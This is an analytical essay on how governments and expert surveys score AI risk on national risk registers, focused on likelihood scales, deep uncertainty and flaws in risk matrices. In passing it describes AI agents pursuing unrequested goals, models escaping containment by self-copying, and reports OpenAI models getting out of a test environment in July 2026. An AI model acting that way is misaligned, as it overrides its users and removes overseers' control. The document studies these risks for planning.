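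Policy Horizons Canada warned that the scenarios in its report on 35 disruptions, including AI, were not forecasts and that the report did not necessarily represent the government's views. Its later *Foresight on AI* (2025), the first report from a project across several departments, covers AI alone. It sets out ten insights into how AI's abilities, adoption and use might develop, and cautions that the technology could advance too fast for decision makers to keep up.

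### What each treatment gives a planner

A government's risk assessment can score AI, describe it without a score, or leave it out. The American and Canadian work covers the first two approaches, and the UK's grid is an example of the third.

| Assessment | Year | Time horizon | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy Horizons Canada | 2024 | one to more than ten years | scored: sixth of 35 on likelihood and impact combined |
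| Willis and colleagues, for the US government | 2024 | 30 years, with trends over the next ten | described, with no likelihood |
| US National Risk Register | ordered in 2025 | not public | not public |
| UK Chronic Risks Analysis | 2025 | "short-term" and "longer-term" | described, with no likelihood or impact score |
| UK National Risk Register | 2026 | two years for malicious risks, five for others | absent from the grid, but mentioned in the text |

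The Canadian exercise was a survey about social change and the American one was a study of civilisation-scale disasters, whereas the British register is a working list of national emergencies. The fact that Canadians scored AI therefore doesn't prove that British emergency planners could.

A minister deciding which subjects deserve attention would find the Canadian ranking most useful, because it ranks AI alongside housing, health care and war. It would be little use to a hospital manager preparing for an emergency, who would need to know what might fail and for how long. The RAND chapter is more useful to an engineer or a regulator because it identifies points where someone could intervene, but it doesn't help a treasury choose between spending on AI and on asteroid detection.

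The American researchers kept AI in the same table as the hazards with numbers, wrote "deeply uncertain" in the likelihood column and gave the quality of the evidence in the next column. A reader can see at once that there is no likelihood figure, and why. The UK government could do the same without inventing a score. Its overview grid shows 95 risks and no sign that officials considered AI.

Willis and colleagues also drew a chart that shows how far the harm would spread and how good the evidence is, with no likelihood axis. AI appears on it twice, once for its effects on existing risks and once for "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a system that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks but does not share their goals. Having two entries avoids a weakness of the Canadian survey, where a single rating covered everything from biased software to attacks on infrastructure.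 Readers who doubt that unaligned artificial general intelligence is possible can also set that entry aside and still take the other one seriously.

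## What results do experts get when they score AI on these scales?

Experts usually rate AI risk high when researchers ask them for the percentages and death tolls that governments left out. In an Australian exercise based on the UK method, the answers for loss of control match the scores British officials give a pandemic, but the match is weaker than it looks because the two groups were asked different questions.

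### Borrowing the impact scale

The UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee had already used the register's impact scale, but not its likelihood bands, in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report on the kind of AI behind chatbots. The committee found little consistency in how authorities describe AI risks, so it adopted the register's bands for deaths, casualties and economic cost as a "helpful yardstick". It stressed that its own ratings were only approximate.

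The committee judged that the most immediate security risks over the next three years would have minor to moderate impacts, which means at most 200 deaths. This is plausible given its figures for past harm. Terrorists killed 93 people in England and Wales between April 2003 and March 2021, about five a year. If AI doubled that rate, the extra deaths in a year would still fall in the lowest band. The WannaCry cyber attack of 2017 hit 30% of the health service's trusts and cost £92 million, which falls in the second-lowest band for cost.

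Some of the committee's worst cases don't fit these bands. In one, AI-made images of child sexual abuse become so common that the police can't cope. In another, foreign or domestic interference leaves people disputing an election result for years. Neither has an obvious death toll or financial cost. A risk owner could score them on the register's other impact measures, but the committee kept only the three that are easiest to count.

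The committee treated catastrophic risk separately. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* records the House of Lords debate on the report. One speaker said that catastrophic risks were defined as about 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, which is where the register's top impact band begins. The same speaker said witnesses believed such events were unlikely in the next few years but not impossible. On the intelligence analysts' yardstick, "unlikely" would get the register's highest likelihood score. The witnesses presumably meant something much lower, but without a percentage nobody can tell how much lower.

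### The Australian stress test

Good Ancestors, an Australian policy charity, asked experts about both the likelihood and the severity of AI risks for its *AI Legislation Stress Test*, published in August 2025. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, had already called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until the government worked out which risks existing regulators could handle.

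The charity surveyed 64 experts in AI, public policy, cyber security, national security and law. They came from universities, law firms and AI labs, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for the study. In its public summaries, Good Ancestors describes the experts' backgrounds but not how it selected them. They assessed five threats:

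- unreliable agent actions, in which an AI agent does what the user wants but makes errors or invents results
- unauthorised agent actions, in which an agent competently pursues something the user did not ask for
- open-weight misuse, in which people strip the safeguards from a model that anyone can download
- access to dangerous capabilities, in which a model helps more people to mount cyber attacks or build weapons of mass destruction
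- loss of control, in which a lab's model escapes control by copying itself, improving itself or getting past containment

For each threat, the experts judged how likely it was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years. Moderate harm meant more than nine deaths, more than 18 casualties or a cost above A$20 million. They separately judged how severe the harm could be if it occurred, and whether the government's current measures were adequate. The table gives the spread of answers from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to an Australian government consultation on cyber security.

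| Threat | Experts who put the chance at 55% or more | Experts who expected at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs | Experts who called current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Open-weight misuse | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

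*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) gives the report's headline figures. The article, written by the same team for The Strategist, an Australian defence think tank's commentary site, puts access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% likely and loss of control at 10–20%. It estimates that if dangerous capabilities did cause harm, the toll would be 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion in damage a year. The harm need not include both, since a country could lose A$2 billion to cyber crime without anyone dying.

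These ranges are probably medians rather than averages. Good Ancestors reports a "median evaluation" of "Likely or Probable" for two of the threats, which suggests that experts chose from a list of phrases tied to percentages. If so, 10–20% is the range tied to the phrase that the middle expert on the panel chose for loss of control.

The experts' answers varied widely around the median. Nearly one in five thought loss of control was more likely than not to cause harm above the threshold. On severity, 54% rated it catastrophic, meaning more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs, while 26% expected fewer than 41 deaths and less than A$200 million in costs. For dangerous capabilities, 42% chose catastrophic and 23% chose one of the two lowest levels.

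The experts seem to have treated likelihood and severity as separate questions. They thought unreliable agents were the most likely threat to cause harm but expected relatively modest damage from them, and they thought loss of control was less likely but more damaging. If they had only been expressing a general worry about AI, they would probably have rated the same threats highest on both scales.

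### Is loss of control comparable to a pandemic?

An article in The Strategist describes losing control of AI systems as "comparable to pandemics in likelihood and consequence", using the UK assessment as a benchmark. On the UK grid, a likelihood of 10–20% scores 4 and a catastrophic impact scores 5, which are the scores the UK government gives a pandemic.

The likelihoods, however, are for different kinds of event. British officials estimate the chance of one specified disaster, a severe pandemic. The Australian experts estimated the chance of any harm above a low threshold. Combining their two answers pairs the probability of a fairly small incident with the damage from a very large one.

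The size of the error depends on how often an incident that passed the threshold would become a catastrophe. The table shows how the UK likelihood score for the catastrophe itself would change, assuming a 15% chance of passing the threshold, which is the middle of the range.

| Share of incidents that become catastrophic | Chance of a catastrophe within five years | UK likelihood score |
|---|---|---|
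| 1 in 2 | 7.5% | 4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.15% | 1 |

The comparison with a pandemic therefore holds only if at least a third of these incidents would be catastrophic. The 54% figure is the share of experts who chose "catastrophic", so it can't be used as the share of incidents. Good Ancestors also asked about "potential" severity, which some experts may have taken to mean the worst case and others the typical one.

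Scoring disease in the Australian way shows the mismatch. The chance that infectious disease will kill more than nine people in Britain within five years is practically 100%, because influenza kills far more than that in an ordinary winter. Disease would then get the maximum likelihood score and sit one column to the right of loss of control.

The Australian "moderate" threshold is lower than the UK's, because Good Ancestors used the UK's bands for deaths but gave some of them different names. Its "moderate" band is 9–40 deaths, which the UK calls "limited", and the UK's "moderate" band starts at 41. A British planner who relied on the label would think the experts had given a likelihood of 10–20% to an event more than four times as deadly as the one they were asked about. Raising the threshold to 41 deaths would lower the likelihoods, but the published answers aren't enough to work out by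 how much. The renaming doesn't affect the impact score for loss of control, because "catastrophic" starts above 1,000 deaths on both scales.

The top band has no upper limit, so a score of 5 for two events means only that both would pass the same minimum. Some Australian experts may have thought loss of control would be as deadly as a severe pandemic, or much worse, but they could not record either view on the scale. Good Ancestors also kept the UK's bands for Australia, which has well under half the UK's population, so 1,000 deaths would be a larger share of the population there.

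The figures for dangerous capabilities need a different correction, because British officials would treat these as malicious risks and assess them over two years instead of five. A 40–50% chance over five years scores 5 for likelihood. If the chance is the same every year, that is about 18–24% over two years, which scores 4. The estimate of 201–1,000 deaths scores 4 for impact. Infosecurity Magazine reported the same likelihood score for the register's cyber attacks on police, water and data systems, but their impact score is one step lower.

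The claim that other AI risks are in a similar range to attacks on critical infrastructure is therefore reasonable for dangerous capabilities. But an AI-assisted attack on a water company is also an attack on critical infrastructure, so the same event could count under both headings. The annual toll is also a problem, because thousands of AI-assisted frauds could add up to A$2 billion in a year without including any single event that the UK would put on its grid.

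There is still a case for putting loss of control on the grid after correcting the pandemic comparison. At 1.5% over five years, it would still be in the top row. *Navigating Risks in 2025* (2025), a summary of the previous edition by BCI, a professional body for business continuity, also puts large chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and a failure of the electricity transmission system in that row, with lower likelihoods than a pandemic. Even a 0.15% chance over five years would be well above 1 in 100,000 a year, the general minimum officials used for entry in 2019.

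### A larger panel and a better question

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) avoided the main flaw in the Australian design by estimating the probability of catastrophe separately from that of smaller incidents. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 areas of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons. For each area, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

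The researchers at the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the whole panel's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

The panel came from four sources: an email list of conference attendees, authors and referrals; colleagues nominated by participants; professional networks; and experts who volunteered. Of the 826 people invited through the list and the nominations, 163 took part. Everyone needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The experts gave these probabilities only for areas they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

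"Catastrophic" meant something far worse than it does in the UK register: more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. On average, the experts gave at least a 10% chance of this to 18 of the 24 areas if organisations and governments continued their existing practices. They then repeated the exercise assuming everyone made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five areas with the most severe expected harm.

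| Risk area | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if practices continue | 95% interval for the average | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

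Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with people's, is the area closest to loss of control. With practical efforts, its average fell by 8 percentage points, from about 17% to 9%.

The intervals show how precisely the researchers know the panel's average, not how much individual experts disagreed. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most over how much probability to give the extremes. They also disagreed on priorities. When each expert picked the three areas that concerned them most, only 27% chose weapons and cyber attacks, the most common pick.

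All 24 averages are above 5%, even with practical efforts, and none is above 21.5%. Every area would therefore score 4 for likelihood on the UK grid. If each catastrophe scored 5 for impact, all 24 would share a box with the pandemic, and the grid could not rank them. The grid would also not show progress, since practical efforts would nearly halve the risk from dangerous capabilities without changing its score.

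### What counts as a catastrophe

In the Delphi study, either a million deaths or US$100 billion in losses was enough for an outcome to count as "catastrophic", so the finding about 18 areas does not mean that experts see 18 separate 10% chances of a million deaths. The financial threshold is a much lower bar than the one for deaths. Together, the two thresholds equate one death with US$100,000, whereas the UK's top band, which starts at about 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, equates one death with £10 million. An expert who expected AI to cause expensive failures but few deaths could reasonably have given "catastrophic" a good share of the 100 points.

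Losses that build up slowly might also have counted toward the financial minimum. Saeri and colleagues first set that minimum at US$10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already seemed to cause more damage than that every year. If respondents added up losses over the whole period, US$20 billion a year would reach the new minimum by 2030. British officials would call such losses chronic and would not place them on the grid.

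The impact on the UK would also depend on the kind of catastrophe. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 would be in the UK, which scores 5. If US$100 billion in losses were spread in proportion to the size of each economy, the UK's share would be two or three billion pounds, which scores 4.

The 24 probabilities can't be combined into one either. If 18 areas each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask the experts for a combined probability and the catastrophes are probably linked. For instance, a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The University of Queensland (2026) told the press that the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI over five years.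 That is a safe minimum, but it is of little use to a planner because the panel gave dangerous capabilities alone twice that probability.

### Can anyone trust these numbers?

People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do. Saeri and colleagues accept this and add that experts may be especially concerned about the areas they chose to rate. The problem could be worse in the Australian study because Good Ancestors uses the results to argue for an AI safety institute and a new AI law.

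The two studies also can't independently confirm each other. Alexander Saeri, who led the Delphi study, contributed to the Australian one, and Greg Sadler, lead author of the Australian report, co-authored the Delphi study. Many of the Delphi study's authors were also on its panel.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of the national security professionals surveyed thought the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. The respondents included former US under secretaries and retired senior officers, who are less likely than AI risk researchers to have built careers on the subject. But they were judging whether the risk was tolerable, and someone with a very low tolerance could give that answer while thinking a catastrophe improbable. The survey also had support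 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

Another objection is that these experts have no record of accurate predictions. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of good forecasts. Other surveys have also produced much lower numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly.

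Much of the gap could come from the definitions. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, while the Delphi study's minimum is one million deaths. If catastrophes became ten times rarer with every tenfold rise in deaths, a 21.5% chance of at least a million deaths would imply about a 0.03% chance of at least 800 million. That is within the 0.01–0.35% range that Saeri and colleagues quote from forecasting tournaments. Nobody knows whether AI catastrophes follow such a rule, and an AI system that escaped control might do little damage or an enormous amount. The calculation shows only that both sets of numbers could be right. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a median, while the Delphi figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up.

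Saeri and colleagues say their results are broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", meaning a factor of ten. That is a large margin on a five-point scale. Dividing 21.5% by ten gives about 2%, which lowers the UK score from 4 to 3. Dividing 10% by ten gives 1%, which is on the border between scores of 2 and 3.

Defenders of expert scoring can reply that the register has the same weakness, as the officials' estimate for new diseases before Covid-19 showed. This is a fair point against anyone who accepts the register's scores but dismisses experts' scores for AI, though it doesn't make either set more accurate.

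The objection that the events are vague is harder to answer. Competition between AI developers, for example, is a condition rather than an event, and in 2030 people could disagree about whether it had caused a given disaster. Saeri and colleagues reduced the problem by giving all the experts the same definitions and fixed thresholds for harm, but they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different routes to the same threshold.

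The Australian definition of loss of control includes a lab losing control of a model that gets past containment measures. In July 2026, less than a year after the survey, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment, so by that definition control was arguably lost, at least briefly. But the event the experts scored also required A$20 million of damage in Australia, which the incident isn't known to have caused.

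A government could remove most of this vagueness by writing the scenario first, as risk owners already do. It could describe one way a lab loses control of a model, specify the number of deaths and the time period, and then ask a panel for the probability. Good Ancestors has offered its method, threat definitions and scenarios to regulators and security agencies so they can repeat the exercise. If the agencies chose their own panel, they could also find out how much the original result depended on who was asked.

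## Can a likelihood score express deep uncertainty about AI progress?

Experts who agree on a precise scenario for an AI emergency can still give it very different likelihoods, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Officials could combine their estimates into a single score from 1 to 5, but the score would depend heavily on the method they used. A reader who saw only the score could not tell that the experts had disagreed.

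### When uncertainty is deep

Uncertainty can be wide without being deep. Suppose hydrologists have a century of records for a river and agree that the chance of a severe flood is between 1% and 4% a year, most likely 2%. They don't know whether a flood will come or its exact probability, but they agree on how the river behaves and on the range of probabilities. Officials can plot the 2% estimate with uncertainty lines from 1% to 4% and lose very little information.

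Under deep uncertainty, according to RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, experts may be unable to agree on the model of the system, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A UK risk owner needs all three. The model supplies the scenario, the probabilities supply the likelihood score, and the values determine how deaths, money and public outrage combine into one impact score.

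*Levels of Uncertainty* (2021) summarises a four-level scheme by the policy researcher Warren Walker and colleagues. At level 2, analysts can confidently give each of several possible futures a probability. At level 3, several systems interact, and analysts can identify a range of plausible outcomes but can't confidently give them probabilities. Levels 3 and 4 count as deep uncertainty. The register's likelihood bands suit level 2 well, because they depend on somebody being able to supply a probability that others will accept.

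Whether a question counts as deeply uncertain depends partly on how analysts choose to treat it. The university lecture notes *Deep Uncertainty* use future sea-level rise as an example of both deep uncertainty and uncertainty described by a probability distribution based on expert judgement. They also list the long-term impact of AI as deeply uncertain, because it depends on technological, social and political developments that nobody can predict.

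### How fast will AI improve?

The UK government commissioned the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February with advice from 28 countries. According to a summary by the think tank IISD, the report describes AI progress up to 2030 as uncertain, although current trends point to continued improvement. A five-year assessment made in 2026 would have to cover that whole period.

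"Continued improvement" could describe very different futures. If the five-month doubling time that the AI Security Institute found for cyber tasks holds for five years, the tasks that models can complete will become about 4,000 times longer. If the doubling time lengthens to ten months, they will become 64 times longer. An expert could defend either assumption with the same data, since the data can't show when a trend will slow down.

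Forecasts of harm depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 is 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. On the UK likelihood bands, the first scores 1 and the second is on the border between 2 and 3.

To get a single likelihood, officials would also need a probability of rapid progress. If they treated the two medians as one person's views and put that probability at 10%, the overall figure would be about 0.17%, which scores 1. At 20%, it would be about 0.26%, which scores 2. The score would therefore depend on how likely rapid progress is, which the experts can't settle.

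### Three experts, one score

In a hypothetical example, officials have to combine three such views. One expert thinks AI progress will stall and gives an AI emergency a 0.1% chance within the assessment period. Another expects recent trends to continue and says 3%. A third expects AI to speed up its own development and says 30%. On the UK scale, these estimates score 1, 3 and 5.

| How officials combine the views | Result | UK likelihood score |
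|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the three and divide by three | 11% | 4 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the three and take the cube root | 2.1% | 3 |
| Median: take the middle view | 3% | 3 |

A score of 4 is correct for an official who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, even though none of the experts would have chosen it. The overall chance is then the arithmetic mean of 0.1%, 3% and 30%, or about 11%. This mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean is much more sensitive to the lowest. If the first expert said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean would fall to just under 1%, which scores 2, but the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

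The averages also don't show how quickly the assessment could change. If all three experts had agreed on 11%, the next year's evidence would probably change their estimate only a little. When the 11% comes from a three-way split, evidence that the third expert was right would raise it to 30%, and evidence that the first was right would cut it to 0.1%. Planners would want to know about such a split, since it gives them a strong reason to watch how AI develops.

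### Is "deep uncertainty" an excuse?

Some specialists in expert judgement think the phrase "deep uncertainty" excuses analysts too easily from giving probabilities. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, a paper on ice sheets and sea levels, calls it a "fig leaf" and points out that risk analysts have always dealt with rare disasters, such as nuclear accidents and earthquakes, for which data are scarce and the models are untested. In these specialists' view, a probability expresses how strongly an expert believes something, so analysts can't claim not to know the probabilities. They only have to question experts carefully and combine the answers by a traceable method.

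One such method gives more weight to experts whose past probabilities have proved accurate. In the invented example, the arithmetic mean would drop below 5%, and the score from 4 to 3, if the expert who said 30% had a weight of less than about 12% and the other two shared the rest equally. Officials could test the experts on questions about AI that will soon be settled, such as how models will do on a benchmark next year. But someone who predicts benchmarks well may have no special insight into whether an AI system would escape human control.

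*Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* defends an older, stricter meaning of uncertainty, in which there is no firm basis for probabilities. Some probability can always be calculated, but the calculation doesn't supply that basis. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel take a similar position. The uncertainties they think probabilities can't handle include disputes over the structure of a model and cases where experts can't agree on probabilities.

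The specialists in expert judgement seem right that a lack of data doesn't justify declining to give an estimate. UK officials already score hostile acts largely by judgement, so they can't consistently refuse to score an AI emergency just because that would take judgement too. But the specialists are defending a careful process that produces a full spread of probabilities and a record of where it came from, all of which the grid reduces to one of five scores.

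UK officials may have paid less attention to risks that are hard to score. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told the House of Lords committee on risk planning that the NSRA did not sufficiently explore risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. His evidence drew on twelve interviews with civil servants and predates the 2022 review.

### Two years or five?

The assessment period can change a score even when everyone agrees on the annual chance. If an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once is 19% over two years, which scores 4, and 41% over five years, which scores 5. The choice of period matters across much of the scale, as the table shows.

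| Constant chance per year | Score over two years | Score over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1 | 2 |
| 0.3% | 2 | 3 |
| 2% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 |

A break-in by an AI agent would count as malicious if a criminal directed the agent, and presumably as an accident if nobody did. The accident could score one point higher even if both events involved the same software and did the same damage.

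The UK government wrote in 2023 that officials assess non-malicious risks over five years because they can do so "with confidence". An AI agent acting without instructions would count as non-malicious, but it depends on technology that is changing as fast as any attacker's. The government's reasoning therefore better supports assessing this risk over two years, as officials do for malicious risks.

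### A likelihood that doubles every year

However, two years may be too short to notice a growing danger. For example, one expert might think the chance of an AI emergency will stay at 0.2% a year, while another thinks it will start at 0.2% and double every year. These figures are also invented, and a doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete does not imply a doubling in the chance of an emergency.

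| | Stays at 0.2% a year | Doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within two years | 0.4% (score 2) | 0.6% (score 2) |
| Chance within five years | 1.0% (score 2) | 6.1% (score 4) |

Experts who start from the same annual risk but disagree about whether it will stay constant or double each year would give similar likelihoods over two years. Over five years, the likelihood is about six times as high if the risk doubles annually, and half of that likelihood comes from the final year. The shorter period makes the estimate more reliable by leaving out the years they disagree about.

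Defenders of the register can reply that officials would notice the chance growing, since Jarvis told MPs that they keep the assessment "under continual review". In the doubling example, if officials recalculated the two-year chance every year, it would rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, 2.4%, 4.7% and then 9.4%. The score would rise to 3 after one year and to 4 after four years.

That would work if planners could respond within two years. Some of the capability to respond to a runaway AI system might take longer to build, particularly if ministers needed new powers from Parliament. According to IISD, Bengio's team described a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. A likelihood score calculated over two years favours waiting, because it stays low until the danger is close.

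### Why a grid can rank risks in the wrong order

Even if officials knew every probability exactly, the grid could still mislead them. Judged on deaths alone, a 26% chance of an event that kills 201 people ranks above a 24% chance of one that kills 1,000, because both have an impact score of 4 but the first has a likelihood score of 5 and the second a score of 4. Multiplying probability by deaths reverses the order, giving about 52 expected deaths for the first event and 240 for the second.

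Critics call this kind of error risk inversion. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) treats risk as probability multiplied by impact and shows that the error follows from the shape of the boxes. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument step by step.

Points of equal risk on the chart form a downward-sloping curve, because a higher probability has to go with a lower impact to keep the product the same. The sides of the boxes are vertical or horizontal, so the curve must cut through the boxes. If a red box (highest priority) shares a side with a green box (lowest priority), a curve through the middle of that side leaves part of the green box above it and part of the red box below it. Some "green" risks are then larger than some "red" ones.

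Cox concluded that a matrix can reliably separate the largest risks from the smallest only if red and green boxes never touch, so it needs at least three colours. He also required that a rising line from a green box to a red one pass through an intermediate box, and that extreme boxes containing the same levels of risk have the same colour. Together, these rules make the whole leftmost column and bottom row green and keep red out of the next column and row. A three-by-three or four-by-four matrix has only one colouring that satisfies them.

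The UK's logarithmic scales turn the equal-risk curves into straight diagonal lines, but these still cut through the square boxes, so the problem remains. In the box for 5–25% likelihood and 201–1,000 deaths, the expected toll can range from about 10 to 250. Cox called this range compression, meaning that very different risks get the same rating. He calculated that typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

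Another difficulty with the UK grid is that each step up its impact scale multiplies deaths by five but cost by ten, so no single set of colours could be right for both. For example, a risk with likelihood 4 and impact 3 has about the same expected deaths as one with likelihood 3 and impact 4, but about half the expected cost, if both are in the middle of their boxes.

Cox's most serious finding is that matrices can be "worse than useless" for sets of risks in which the likelier ones do less harm. For example, a two-by-two matrix might have scales that run from 0 to 1 and divide at 0.5, and be used to rank risks whose probability and impact add up to 0.8. A risk with a probability and impact of 0.4 each is rated low, and the product of its scores is 0.16. A risk with a probability of 0.7 and an impact of 0.1 is rated medium, but its product is 0.07. Every medium risk in this set has a smaller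 product than every low one, so a planner who used the matrix to pick the larger of a low and a medium risk would always be wrong, while one who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The more damaging AI threats may also be the less likely ones, since the Australian panel thought loss of control would do more damage than unreliable agents but was much less likely. Five threats are too few to be sure of the pattern, but a grid that ranked them by likelihood and impact could easily get the order wrong.

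Critics disagree about the remedy. Cox advised people to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgements behind them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) described 24 problems with the matrices and argued for replacing them with fully quantitative methods. Using exact figures instead of boxes would fix the ranking of 26% and 24%. It would help much less with the three experts' estimates of 0.1%, 3% and 30%, since officials would still have to choose a figure between them.

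### Assumptions that change the order

The people who run a national risk assessment also make choices that readers rarely see. Boyd and Wilson, who study catastrophic risks, tested the effect of these choices in a March 2023 paper in *Risk Analysis*. They invented six risks and ranked them by expected deaths while changing the severity of the scenario, the time horizon (one year or fifty), the discount on future deaths (0% or 3% a year) and the decision rule. The order of priority changed in seven of their eight analyses.

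On a chart of the same six risks, three clustered in the region that a risk matrix marks as the highest priority, even though one of them had twenty times the expected deaths of another. A reader might notice this difference on a chart with labelled logarithmic axes, but not on one with only coloured boxes.

Their larger complaint was that governments leave out most global catastrophes. Boyd and Wilson looked at five national risk assessments, and the researcher Kevin Kohler looked at nine, and they found few if any such risks. Norwegian officials mentioned in one sentence that a large volcanic eruption could cool the earth by several degrees, but didn't discuss how that would affect the world. According to Kohler, the European Commission recommends that governments include any risk, however rare, that could cost more than 0.6% of national income, and ideally look 25 to 35 years ahead. The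 UK looks at most five years ahead.

Boyd and Wilson argued that several risks to human survival have a higher expected death toll than everything normally included in national risk registers, even over a single year and counting only people alive now. An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year, the general minimum for entry in 2019, would mean about 690 expected deaths a year if it killed everyone in Britain.

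The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows whether the true chance of such an AI catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, a thousand times higher or practically zero. Boyd and Wilson accepted that the probabilities are highly uncertain, but replied that governments already list risks whose probabilities are also highly uncertain. In 2015 Swiss officials put the yearly chance of a certain severe solar storm at 1 in 80, and in 2020 at 1 in 1,700. Over five years, those figures score 4 and 2 on the UK scale. Later evidence from tree rings suggests that large solar storms may be much more common than scientists thought, so the figure could rise again.

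This is a good reason not to exclude AI merely because its likelihood is uncertain. But the likelihood of solar storms is easier to estimate, because scientists can look for traces of past storms to narrow the range, and there is no comparable record of past AI catastrophes.

### No ceiling on impact, and no agreed worst case

The top impact band has no upper limit, which matters most for the catastrophes that experts disagree about. Suppose that, within five years, an industrial accident has a 0.1% chance of killing 1,100 people and AI has a 0.005% chance of killing everyone in Britain, about 69 million people. Both risks get the lowest likelihood score and the highest impact score, so they share a box. But the expected number of deaths is about one for the accident and about 3,450 for the AI catastrophe.

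Under Cox's theorem that box would be green, but the theorem assumes that impact has a maximum. Without one, the box contains some of the smallest risks on the grid and some of the largest. His rule for mixed boxes would give it an intermediate colour, which would be too severe for the accident and too mild for the extinction.

A new top impact band could help, but it would need to go very high. Kohler found that only Switzerland and the Netherlands had impact categories that reached roughly the harm done by Covid-19, and even they would give a worse pandemic the same impact score as Covid-19.

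Disagreement about probability can also affect the impact score, because the reasonable worst case leaves out "highly unlikely variations". The phrase can't mean a 5–25% likelihood for the whole scenario, as the yardstick defines it, since the register includes scenarios with a likelihood below 0.2%. The rule makes more sense if it means leaving out the rarest ways an event could unfold, but then the risk's owner has to know how common each one would be.

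For river floods, the risk's owner can estimate from records how severe an event is likely to be. For AI, the estimate depends on which expert the owner asks. Suppose two experts both see a 12% chance of a serious incident involving AI agents. One thinks half of such incidents would kill about 30 people and only 1 in 100 would kill more than 1,000. The other thinks half would kill more than 1,000. If the owner leaves out anything rarer than 1 in 20, the first expert's worst case has an impact score of 2 for deaths and the second's has a score of 5. Each worst case has a likelihood of 6%, which scores 4. The experts disagree only about probabilities, but the disagreement changes the impact score and leaves the likelihood score the same.

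Uncertainty lines might not reveal this, because officials choose a scenario first and then draw the lines for it. If the owner adopted the first expert's scenario, the second expert's catastrophe would be a different scenario rather than an extreme end of the line, and it might never appear on the grid.

### How much can uncertainty lines show?

Defenders of the grid can argue that most of these criticisms expect too much of a planning tool. The UK government wrote in its 2026 guide that "we cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold", and a hospital that needs a generator doesn't have to know whether a score of 4 should be a 3. *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems* supports a similar approach. Its taxonomy matches each method to the kinds of consequence and uncertainty it can handle, so a tool that fails for one risk may work for another.

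The defence would be stronger if the government used the grid only to build general capacity. But in the same guide, it told businesses and planners that its standard scales let them "compare different threats accurately and prioritise their actions". It also listed the country's most significant risks "based on likelihood and impact". Both uses depend on the order of the risks, which Cox's argument calls into question.

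The entry for digital resilience failure is the best evidence that the format can represent great uncertainty. Infosecurity Magazine reported likelihood and impact ranges for it that cover nine of the grid's 25 boxes. Across those ranges, expected deaths run from about 0.4 (a 1% chance of 41 deaths) to 250 (a 25% chance of 1,000 deaths), which is about 600 times as many.

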